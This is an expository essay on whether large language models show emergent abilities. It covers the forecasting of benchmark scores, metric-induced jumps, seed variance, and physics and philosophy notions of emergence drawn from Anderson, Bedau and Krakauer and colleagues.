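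Many standard benchmarks are multiple-choice, and for these the difficulty has a known cause. A language model assigns each option a probability as a continuation of the text. The tester ignores all other continuations and counts the answer as correct if the right option is the most probable of those listed.

Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and three wrong ones 0.01 each, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 0.04, one wrong option 0.05 and the other two 0.01 each. The right answer has become twice as probable, so the loss on it has fallen, but the larger model gets the question wrong because it gives a wrong option a higher probability. To predict accuracy, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change, and the usual scaling laws do not cover this.

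In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right option. The share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to count only the available options, and fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. It did not recover when they used the Brier score, another partial-credit metric. A smooth metric can therefore still be hard to forecast if it depends on something that doesn't change regularly with scale.

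These correlations are for single questions, and averages can be more predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study by Gadre and colleagues that found clearer trends across dozens of benchmarks combined than on individual ones.

### How often forecasts hold

A method that predicts performance on a few tasks may fail on many others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on the relation between pre-training loss and task performance. Some earlier researchers had reported that this relation follows a straight line after a suitable transformation. The reanalysis found a close fit to such a line in 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. The other 61% are not all unpredictable, because a regular curve of another shape would also count as a failure.

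*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that used simpler related tasks to predict abilities. The study found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable. Emergence in the sense of unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree, whereas under the 2022 definition an ability is either emergent or not.

More recently, Lourie and colleagues describe the record of predicting performance on downstream tasks as mixed. They rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to equal loss have about equal abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer comparing two designs can therefore choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, but can't use the finding to predict which abilities come with a loss that no model has yet reached. Predictions of the loss itself also become less reliable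 far beyond the runs used to make them. When the researchers fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because estimates of the minimum loss varied so much.

Developers often change the training data between one model and the next, and equal loss then no longer implies equal ability. Snell and colleagues had modest success in predicting the effect of such a change. They compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their data. From the 3-billion-parameter models alone, they correctly predicted that the second version would begin to beat chance on MMLU earlier than the first.

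### Fits after the fact, and abilities nobody measures

A curve that passes through every known point may have no predictive value. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable constants can exactly fit GPT-3's few-shot addition scores at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, but only if its ceiling is about 80.5%. This implies the absurd forecast that no larger model in the family could do noticeably better than the 175-billion-parameter one. Anyone who has already seen the results can choose the formula, the metric and the points to include until something fits.

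CSET objects that researchers devised the partial-credit metrics, which make sudden jumps look smooth, after the jumps were known. A better test is to hide the largest model's results and predict them from those of the smaller models, as Snell and colleagues and the Pythia study did. This is still not quite a forecast, because a researcher who knows the hidden results can, even unintentionally, choose a method that predicts them. OpenAI and Ruan and colleagues went further and fixed their predictions before the results existed.

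All of these methods also need a test whose results they can predict. An accurate forecast of loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have at that loss, and Wei and colleagues concede that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what models can do from a few-shot prompt. Abilities that nobody thought to measure are unpredicted because nobody tried to predict them, not necessarily because they are hard to predict. Better scaling laws would not help with them, though a wider range of tests might.

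New ways of using a model cause the same problem, because nobody can predict how much a technique will help before someone has thought of it. Ruan and colleagues showed that results from weaker models predict how much chain-of-thought prompting will help stronger ones on maths problems, but they could do so only because other researchers had already thought of asking a model to write out its steps.

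## Emergence as a sharp rise in a curve

A score rises sharply over a range of scale if it stays near chance for much of that range and then makes most of its gain within a small part of it. This definition leaves out forecasting because people can predict a sharp rise and be surprised by a gradual one.

Whether a curve rises sharply depends on the metric, whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic, how widely the tested models are spaced along that axis, and how many questions the test contains. A claim that an ability appears sharply means little without these four details.

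### How a smooth loss can give a steep score

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from the choice of metric. They use "emergence" to mean a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, and their explanation starts with a hypothetical model family in which nothing changes suddenly.

Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

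loss = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

Since loss is minus the logarithm of p, the probability of the correct token,

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and p climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now let the correct answer be K tokens long, and assume that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of an exact match is then about p^K, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about K(1 − p). The number of wrong tokens approximates a partial-credit metric called token edit distance, which counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

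The table below gives both metrics for a five-token answer. The last column shows the size each model would need, as a multiple of the smallest, if α were −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Probability per token (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) | Relative model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 18 |
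| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4,800 |

The first step in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.70, removes one wrong token from the average answer but raises exact match by only 14 percentage points. The step from 0.85 to 0.95 removes half a wrong token but raises exact match by 33 points. Most of the improvement therefore appears at a larger model size when measured by exact match than when measured by the number of wrong tokens.

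The same five models also show how model spacing, test size and the choice of axis affect the way the rise appears. A developer who trained only the models of size 1 and 180 would see exact match jump from 3% to 77%. On a test with 20 questions, the smallest model would more likely than not get every question wrong, and so appear to lack the ability entirely. The exact-match curve is steepest between sizes 4 and 18 on a logarithmic size axis, but between the two smallest models on a linear one.

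On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the exact-match curve to the right without making it steeper. Multiplying the loss by K has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor, so the curve for a five-token answer is the curve for a one-token answer shifted 25-fold in this example. The longer answer looks more emergent because the flat start of its curve falls among the model sizes that people have trained, instead of below the smallest one.

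Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is simplified, since errors in one token are not independent of errors in the next and the error rate varies from token to token. They use the power law only as an illustration.

The GPT-3 scores on three-digit addition show why that last qualification matters. If exact match is p^K, then its negative logarithm is K times the loss per token, so it should also fall as a power law. In the few-shot scores, this negative logarithm falls by 28% between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase in size, and then by 95% between 6.7 and 175 billion, a 26-fold increase. No single power law fits both ranges. Perhaps the loss on these digits began to fall faster, or perhaps a few very easy sums, such as those with a one-digit number, raised the small models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a rival explanation similar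 to the first, by Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law itself has breaks. They accept that some abilities may appear abruptly for that reason and others only because of the metric.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface. They gave the models two worked examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the curves rose smoothly. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K implies.

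The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes how much this proves. It points out that the graphs of the larger test use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% can look gentle. It also objects to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If the problem is 4237 + 5487 = 9724, an answer of 2724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000.

The complaint about the axis is fair. The complaint about edit distance is weaker, because the 2023 paper's argument only requires the metric to detect gradual improvement, and a model that gets three digits out of four right has learned something that a model producing random digits has not. The spacing of the models is a bigger limitation. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the whole disputed rise falls in the 26-fold gap between the last two, where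 a smooth line through the scores has no measurements to support it.

The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any sensible metric. By a numerical score of sharpness, they appeared under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, though according to the survey the cutoff on that score is too strict. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and more than 92% of the cases on it used one of two metrics, exact match or "multiple choice grade", which is the ordinary right-or-wrong score for multiple-choice questions.

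That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If most tasks used one of these two, most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, some combinations will look like jumps by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000.)

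Schaeffer and colleagues had better evidence for the LaMDA family, because BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score. On a question with two options, this is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the right option. If that probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the multiple choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.36 to 0.16. They report that the jumps disappeared with this metric.

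For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt changes. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. In a similar experiment, networks that improved steadily at recognising single handwritten characters appeared to improve suddenly when they got credit only for labelling every character in a set correctly.

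The image experiments are the most convincing of the three because the researchers produced the jump just by changing the scoring rule. They show that a steep curve is not, on its own, evidence of a sudden change in the networks. They can't show how many of the jumps reported for language models arose this way, and the 2023 paper claims only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". It does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and it says so explicitly.

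### Smooth is not the same as forecast, or unchanged inside

The 2023 paper shows that sharpness depends on measurement. Its abstract also calls the smooth curves "predictable", but none of its three tests forecasts a larger model's score, for example by estimating the 175-billion-parameter model's performance from the three smaller ones. The researchers predicted how scores would look under a different metric or with a larger test, and checked this on existing models. A smooth metric can also be hard to forecast, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 with the Brier score.

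The paper also does not rule out changes inside the models. The abstract attributes emergent abilities to the choice of metric "rather than due to fundamental changes in models with scale", but the evidence consists only of outputs. Suppose that small models recall sums from memory and large ones add column by column and carry. If column addition replaces recall at different model sizes for different sums, the average number of wrong digits could fall smoothly as models grow. An edit-distance curve would then show no jump, even though the largest model would be using a procedure that the smallest could not.

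### When only the whole answer counts

Wei replied to critics of emergence in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on his personal blog. He writes that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be unhelpful and arbitrary. For many tasks, exact match is the metric people care about, so a jump in exact match is a real change in what the model is good for, even if another metric rises smoothly.

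The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) illustrates the same point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once that height approaches a metre. Both curves are accurate, and which one is more useful may depend on whether someone is coaching her or organising a race.

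According to Windows on Theory, many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they take several steps, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a chain of 20 independent steps about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the chain about 82% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the 2023 paper, but here the all-or-nothing score measures what the user needs. The post adds that forecasters often can't tell what the steps of a complex task are until some model has solved it.

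Long chains of steps may explain a late jump in correct final answers, but they do not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps also rises suddenly above chance, an objection Wei and colleagues had already raised in 2022.

The disagreement over metrics is partly about what the metric is for. A company deciding whether to sell an automatic bookkeeper needs the exact-match score, while a researcher trying to predict that score may do better with a metric that improves earlier. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it predicted the metric that matters, but wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Some later forecasts from small models have provided such evidence for particular tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and know of no studies on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

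Wei also answers the objections about axes and spacing. He redrew one of the 2022 graphs with an ordinary horizontal axis and could still see the rise between the models with about 7 and 13 billion parameters. He defends the logarithmic axis on the grounds that developers increase model size by multiplication, as with PaLM, which came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On spacing, he grants that a model with one extra parameter would hardly jump from 50% to 90%, so a curve with enough points would probably look continuous. But he thinks the flat stretch before the rise would remain and that nobody could extend it to predict the rise, which is an argument about unpredictability rather than sharpness.

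### Turning points that survive partial credit

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the answer is usually a single letter and small gains can't compound over a sequence of tokens. The score on one question jumps when the correct option becomes more probable than the others. But the average over thousands of questions rises steeply only if many of them switch from wrong to right at about the same scale, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

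In Quanta Magazine (2024), Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, praised the 2023 paper's treatment of multi-step tasks but added, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He believed jumps also appear in the research literature with one-step predictions and continuous metrics. Wei gives the example of a BIG-Bench task, converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, on which even the loss curve has a large kink.

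The most detailed evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested all the copies on 12 tasks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or compute. Copies with equal loss had nearly equal scores, regardless of model size.

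On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tasks were the exam questions of MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the maths problems of GSM8K and its Chinese translation. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on these four tasks.

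Du and colleagues then scored MMLU and C-Eval with two partial-credit metrics, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option question, the full Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options. A model that has learned nothing about the questions averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on option A, but gets 0.75 if it always gives each option 25%. In their models, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed 2.2.

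They make the same criticism of the LaMDA result in the 2023 paper. They had to guess how the scores in its graph were scaled, but on their reading, only the largest LaMDA model beats the Brier score of uniform guessing. If so, the smooth curve mostly shows models becoming less confident in their wrong answers.

This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every flat stretch. But Du and colleagues used only exact match for the two sets of maths problems, so the 2023 explanation could still apply there. Their curve also has a corner, after which scores climb gradually. This shape fits the first half of the definition of sharpness, a long stay near chance, better than the second half, a steep rise.

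From these results they propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. As a formula,

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f increases as L falls. If the amount of training data is fixed and the loss follows L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^β, where N₀ and β are positive constants and L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, the ability appears at

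N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/β)

parameters. This recovers the critical model sizes of the 2022 definition, but it also allows a smaller model to reach the threshold through longer training. The definition has a practical weakness, which Du and colleagues point out. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so the value of 2.2 can't be carried over to another company's models.

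The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes further evidence of sharp change under a continuous metric. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models learned almost nothing. The transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text as well as in accuracy.

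### One run or hundreds

Almost every graph of scores against scale shows one trained model at each size. But a model's starting parameter values and the order of its training data are random, and a number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what the graphs would look like with hundreds of seeds per size.

In one study, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes the results formed two groups: some networks added the longer numbers well, others failed, and few fell in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. But the most common score stayed low until successes outnumbered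 failures, then rose sharply.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and that at five increasing sizes the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises in even steps, from 13.5% to 81.5%. A developer who trains one model per size will see only scores of 5% and 90%. In 57% of cases, the five scores will be failures followed by successes, which looks like emergence at a critical size. In most other cases, the scores will go up and down.

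In this account, the jump between two particular models is real, but its position depends partly on luck. With the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues could pick seeds that gave a sudden rise or seeds that gave a nearly straight line. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created the groups.

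One change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. Single-layer networks, however wide, never managed sums longer than those they had trained on, although they were perfect at the trained lengths. In the experiment that varied depth, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at much greater depths, so someone with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

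The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they approximated this with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family. They replaced parts of the final layers with random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least about 25% with every seed. The losses on the answers also fell into separate groups.

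This experiment supports the general idea, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge than its benchmark suggests. A model that scores near zero on four-option questions is not giving valid answers, so the groups differed mainly in whether the models had relearned the answer format. Rebuilding part of a trained model also introduces much less randomness than training one from scratch.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. On sentences that distinguish the rules, most models with three layers scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but a few scored zero because they consistently followed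 the word-order rule.

Averaging over different models can also hide jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This result is a useful corrective to conclusions based on a few famous models, but the collections mix families with different training data. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise gradually.

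By contrast, the developer of a very large model usually pays for only one full training run. If success on a task depends on the random seed, as it did in these small networks, the developer could know the exact probability of success and still not know whether that model will have the ability.

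## Anderson's sense: new descriptions at new levels

The new-mechanism sense of emergence is about what happens inside the network, and whether it calls for a new and simpler description. This is a separate question from how a model's scores change with size, which a developer can know exactly without knowing how the model arrives at its answers. The idea comes from physics.

### Reduction without construction

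In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson agreed that all ordinary matter, including brains, obeys the same few laws. But he rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knows these laws can reconstruct the world from them. He argued that although cells obey the laws of chemistry and molecules obey the laws of physics, scientists need new concepts at each level, and finding them takes as much creativity as the work at the level below. He was responding to colleagues who held that only the search for basic laws was fundamental science and that everyone else merely applied them.

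His main examples concern symmetry. The laws that govern molecules treat left and right alike. Quantum mechanics then implies that a molecule in a stationary state, one that does not change with time, must have the same symmetry. Ammonia obeys this rule, although chemists draw it as a lopsided pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverted form.

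Anderson then moves to heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide weighs twice as much as ammonia and, by his account, inverts at a tenth of the frequency. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate, though in theory it would. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, and living things make it in only one of its two mirror-image forms. Some crystals would take longer than the age of the universe to switch to the opposite state, which has the same energy.

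The same laws hold for ammonia and for sugar. They favour neither left- nor right-handed molecules, but a sugar molecule is one or the other, and a chemist who studies sugar needs to know which. Physicists call this broken symmetry. In a column published by the American Institute of Physics (1991), Anderson later described it as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that of the forces governing it.

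Some of the new concepts are exact only for infinitely many parts. Three, four or ten particles whirling around each other have no definite shape. A physicist who calls an atomic nucleus football-shaped is applying a concept from large bodies to something that only approximates one. Anderson writes that deriving this shape from the basic laws with a computer would require two impossible steps: solving a problem with infinitely many bodies, then applying the solution to a finite system.

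### What "different" means

The essay never uses the word "emergence". "Different" in its title refers to the new concepts and laws that scientists need for a larger system. Only some of Anderson's examples are also surprising or sudden.

Crystals and superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, both have broken symmetry. According to Anderson, scientists could deduce the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century without complicated reasoning, whereas superconductivity went unexplained for 30 years after physicists had every law they needed. He adds that an intelligent being made of gas might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction. Observers can therefore differ in how much a broken symmetry surprises them, even though it exists independently of them. Anderson does write that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably"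 displays a new symmetry, a phrase that is easy to quote in support of the other senses of emergence, but he takes most of this back in the next paragraph.

Emergence in Anderson's sense also doesn't require a steep curve. The series from ammonia to sugar has no critical size at which inversion stops; inversion just gets slower until nobody can observe it. Anderson also discusses phase transitions, which are mathematically sharp in an infinitely large system. But these differ from a change in test scores with model size, because a metal becomes superconducting as its temperature falls, with no change in the number of atoms.

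### Coarse-graining and effective theories

Physicists get from one level to the next by coarse-graining, which replaces many low-level variables with a few that still predict what the system does. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a fluid. Simulating its molecules requires tracking the position and momentum of each one, which takes six numbers per molecule. A cube of water a thousandth of a millimetre across holds about 30 billion molecules, so it takes about 200 billion numbers to describe. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a handful of averages for the cube, such as density, pressure and velocity, and its equations give the later values of these averages from the present ones. Two streams with the same averages will flow in the same way even if their molecules are arranged differently, so an engineer who knows the averages learns almost nothing more about the flow from the molecules.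 The averages are therefore said to "screen off" the molecules.

Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, requires a many-to-one map from the detailed description to the coarser one, and the coarser one has to remain predictive. Averaging alone doesn't guarantee this. The average telephone number of a city's residents replaces millions of numbers with one, but it predicts nothing about the city.

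The laws that connect the coarse variables form an effective theory, which is approximate and holds only in a limited domain. Fluid dynamics, for example, fails for a gas so thin that its molecules rarely collide.

An effective theory can also become accurate gradually. Rizi gives this formula for the temperature of a gas, in units that leave out a physical constant:

T = (1/3) · m · ⟨v²⟩ · (1 ± 1/√N)

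where m is the mass of a particle, ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed and N is the number of particles. The uncertainty is 10% for 100 particles and 0.1% for a million. Temperature becomes a better concept as N grows, but there is no number of particles at which it first appears. Rizi compares this with language models that learn multi-digit arithmetic only once they are large enough. The comparison is weak, because the formula has no threshold, and a jump in arithmetic scores does not identify any coarse variable inside the model.

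### Weak and strong emergence

The philosopher Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced from the lower level even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is only unexpected given the principles of the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts only by simulating the system step by step. Even a being that could calculate at unlimited speed would have to run the simulation. The definition does not mention anyone's expectations.

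Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. One pattern of five cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can predict without a simulation that an undisturbed glider will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let it run.

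By Bedau's definition, the growth of the R pentomino is weakly emergent and the glider's position is not. The new-mechanism sense nearly reverses this, because "a glider moving diagonally" is a simple higher-level description that predicts what will happen, and there is no known description of this kind for the R pentomino.

Anderson accepts reduction, so he seems far from endorsing strong emergence. But Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, argues that broken symmetry in semiconductors is strongly emergent, because physicists who derive a solid's properties from its particles must use concepts they learned by studying the solid. The dispute is over whether such a derivation still counts as a deduction from the lower level. Chalmers thinks that a being who knew all the low-level facts, not only the laws, could deduce the facts of chemistry. The dispute matters little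 for trained networks, because a developer can always compute their outputs.

### Levels inside a network

People can describe a neural network at several levels. For a model that adds, they might look like this:

| Level | What the description contains | Example for addition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | The network's parameters, and the numbers its neurons produce for a given input | Billions of decimals |
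| Features | Patterns of activation that track something about the input | "The last digit is 7" |
| Circuits | Connected features that together carry out a step | Two digits go in, their sum comes out |
| Algorithm | The procedure as a whole | Add column by column and carry |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs | 556 + 497 = 1,053 |

The comparison with a fluid is imperfect. Molecules change position while the laws that govern them stay fixed and simple. In a trained network, the activations change with every input, and the weights play the role of the laws. But there are billions of weights with different values, so a useful new description has to simplify the weights as well as the activations.

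To show that "add column by column and carry" is an effective theory of a model, a researcher would use it to predict the model's answers to new sums, including the wrong ones. The researcher could also alter the activations that appear to represent a carry and check whether the next digit changes by one. If the description passed these tests, the researcher could predict the model's arithmetic without looking at its weights.

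The search for a shorter, higher-level description of a model might well fail. A model could use thousands of separate rules of thumb for different sums, and the shortest accurate description would then be nearly as long as the network itself. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, who found that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently required "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

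Anderson doubted that simple physical systems had any useful parallel with truly complex biological or cultural ones. The exception he allowed was that taking a system apart is often fruitful, while deducing it from its parts is all but impossible. With neural networks, the difficulty is partly reversed. A developer can compute the behaviour of the whole network from its weights by running the model, but analysing the network is hard.

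### More of what?

In the essay, "more" means more atoms of the same kinds, obeying the same laws. A crystal grows by adding atoms while the existing ones stay as they were, but doubling a language model's parameters usually means training a new model, in which nearly every parameter has a different value. Developers often increase the training data and compute at the same time. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a physical phase transition typically depends on one quantity, such as temperature, whereas "scale" on a graph of test scores stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast amount of human writing, or both.

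"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" calls emergence in physics and chemistry "knowledge-out", because simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed it to. The paper calls emergence in organisms, economies and language models "knowledge-in", because these systems absorb much of their structure from a complex environment.

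Knowledge-in systems can still be emergent. In a flock, for example, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. Anyone claiming emergence has to describe both the local mechanism and the global property. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept the global behaviour as sufficient evidence, because a knowledge-in system may only have copied its environment. If a model stores a separate response for every regularity in its training text, larger models with more text will do more things without any simpler description becoming available, which they call "more is more" rather than "more is different". They admit they have no theory of which tasks need a new organisation and which need only a larger model.

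A jump in performance does not by itself show emergence in Anderson's sense. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last missing piece and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergence.

### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and write that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold. The table's last column gives an invented example of each condition for a network that adds numbers.

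| Condition | What it requires | Possible sign in a network that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More components of a generic kind lead to a new internal organisation with a simpler description | Large networks carry, while small ones recall sums from memory |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change produces an organisation that needs a new description | Carrying replaces recall within a narrow range of sizes |
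| Compression | The system builds compressed representations and uses them to work better | One feature represents a carry for every pair of digits |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" that encodes regularities | A few shared components represent all numbers |
| Generalization | Capabilities from one task help to solve different tasks | The procedure for sums also works for adding times of day |

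A steep curve alone doesn't meet the criticality condition, which also requires a new organisation. The last condition, generalization, is harder to interpret. Researchers usually measure it by behaviour, so a network could meet it without anyone looking inside, yet Krakauer and colleagues insist that outward behaviour is not enough. Their position is consistent only if coarse variables that explain and predict the behaviour are always required and the five conditions are further evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that such variables are the minimum requirement.

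They use the framework to reject double descent as evidence of emergence, which some researchers have proposed it to be. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. Ordinary linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, can produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that a network has reorganised itself.

### Capability and intelligence

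Krakauer and colleagues define "emergent intelligence" more strictly than an emergent capability. A network has an emergent capability if a new coarse-grained organisation inside it lets it do some task. Intelligence means doing "more with less" by using coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. For example, physicists have applied the inverse square law to gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator is not intelligent in this sense because, although it performs many functions, it cannot adapt one of them to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models have at best shown emergent capabilities.

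Part of the argument is about how fast people learn. Monkeys and humans can learn by trial and error to pair symbols differently in two contexts. As they learn, neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, come to represent which context applies. A human who hears the task explained can form the same representation in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. Models do change their behaviour as soon as they receive an instruction, so the claim depends on whether a similar representation forms inside them.

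Kilov (2026) objects in *Emergence is Overrated* that most people would fail this test of intelligence. In one experiment he cites, participants had to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. They had earlier read a story about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress from several sides at once. Only three of 15 thought of aiming several weak rays from different directions. In another experiment, the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved the problem. Experts are also less flexible than they seem. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that human experts mostly do "more with more", and that a machine made of millions of narrow specialists could therefore count as generally intelligent.

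Kilov's evidence is good on breadth but weaker on compression. A chess master who sees a familiar group of pieces as one unit is using a coarse-grained description, though it works only for the kinds of positions that occur in games. Despite his paper's title, Kilov disputes the standard for intelligence but not the five conditions for emergence.

### Does every trained network qualify?

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that a network's abilities are emergent in relation to its neurons, whatever smaller networks can do, so arguments about scale and metrics miss the point. Each artificial neuron adds up weighted signals and applies a simple function to the result. No neuron can recognise a cat, but the network can, and nobody can work out from the neurons alone which abilities the network will have. Developers have to train it to find out, which Havlík compares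 to Bedau's simulations. He adds that large models would have the same abilities even if nobody had ever built small ones to compare them with. This is a good reason not to define emergence by comparing sizes.

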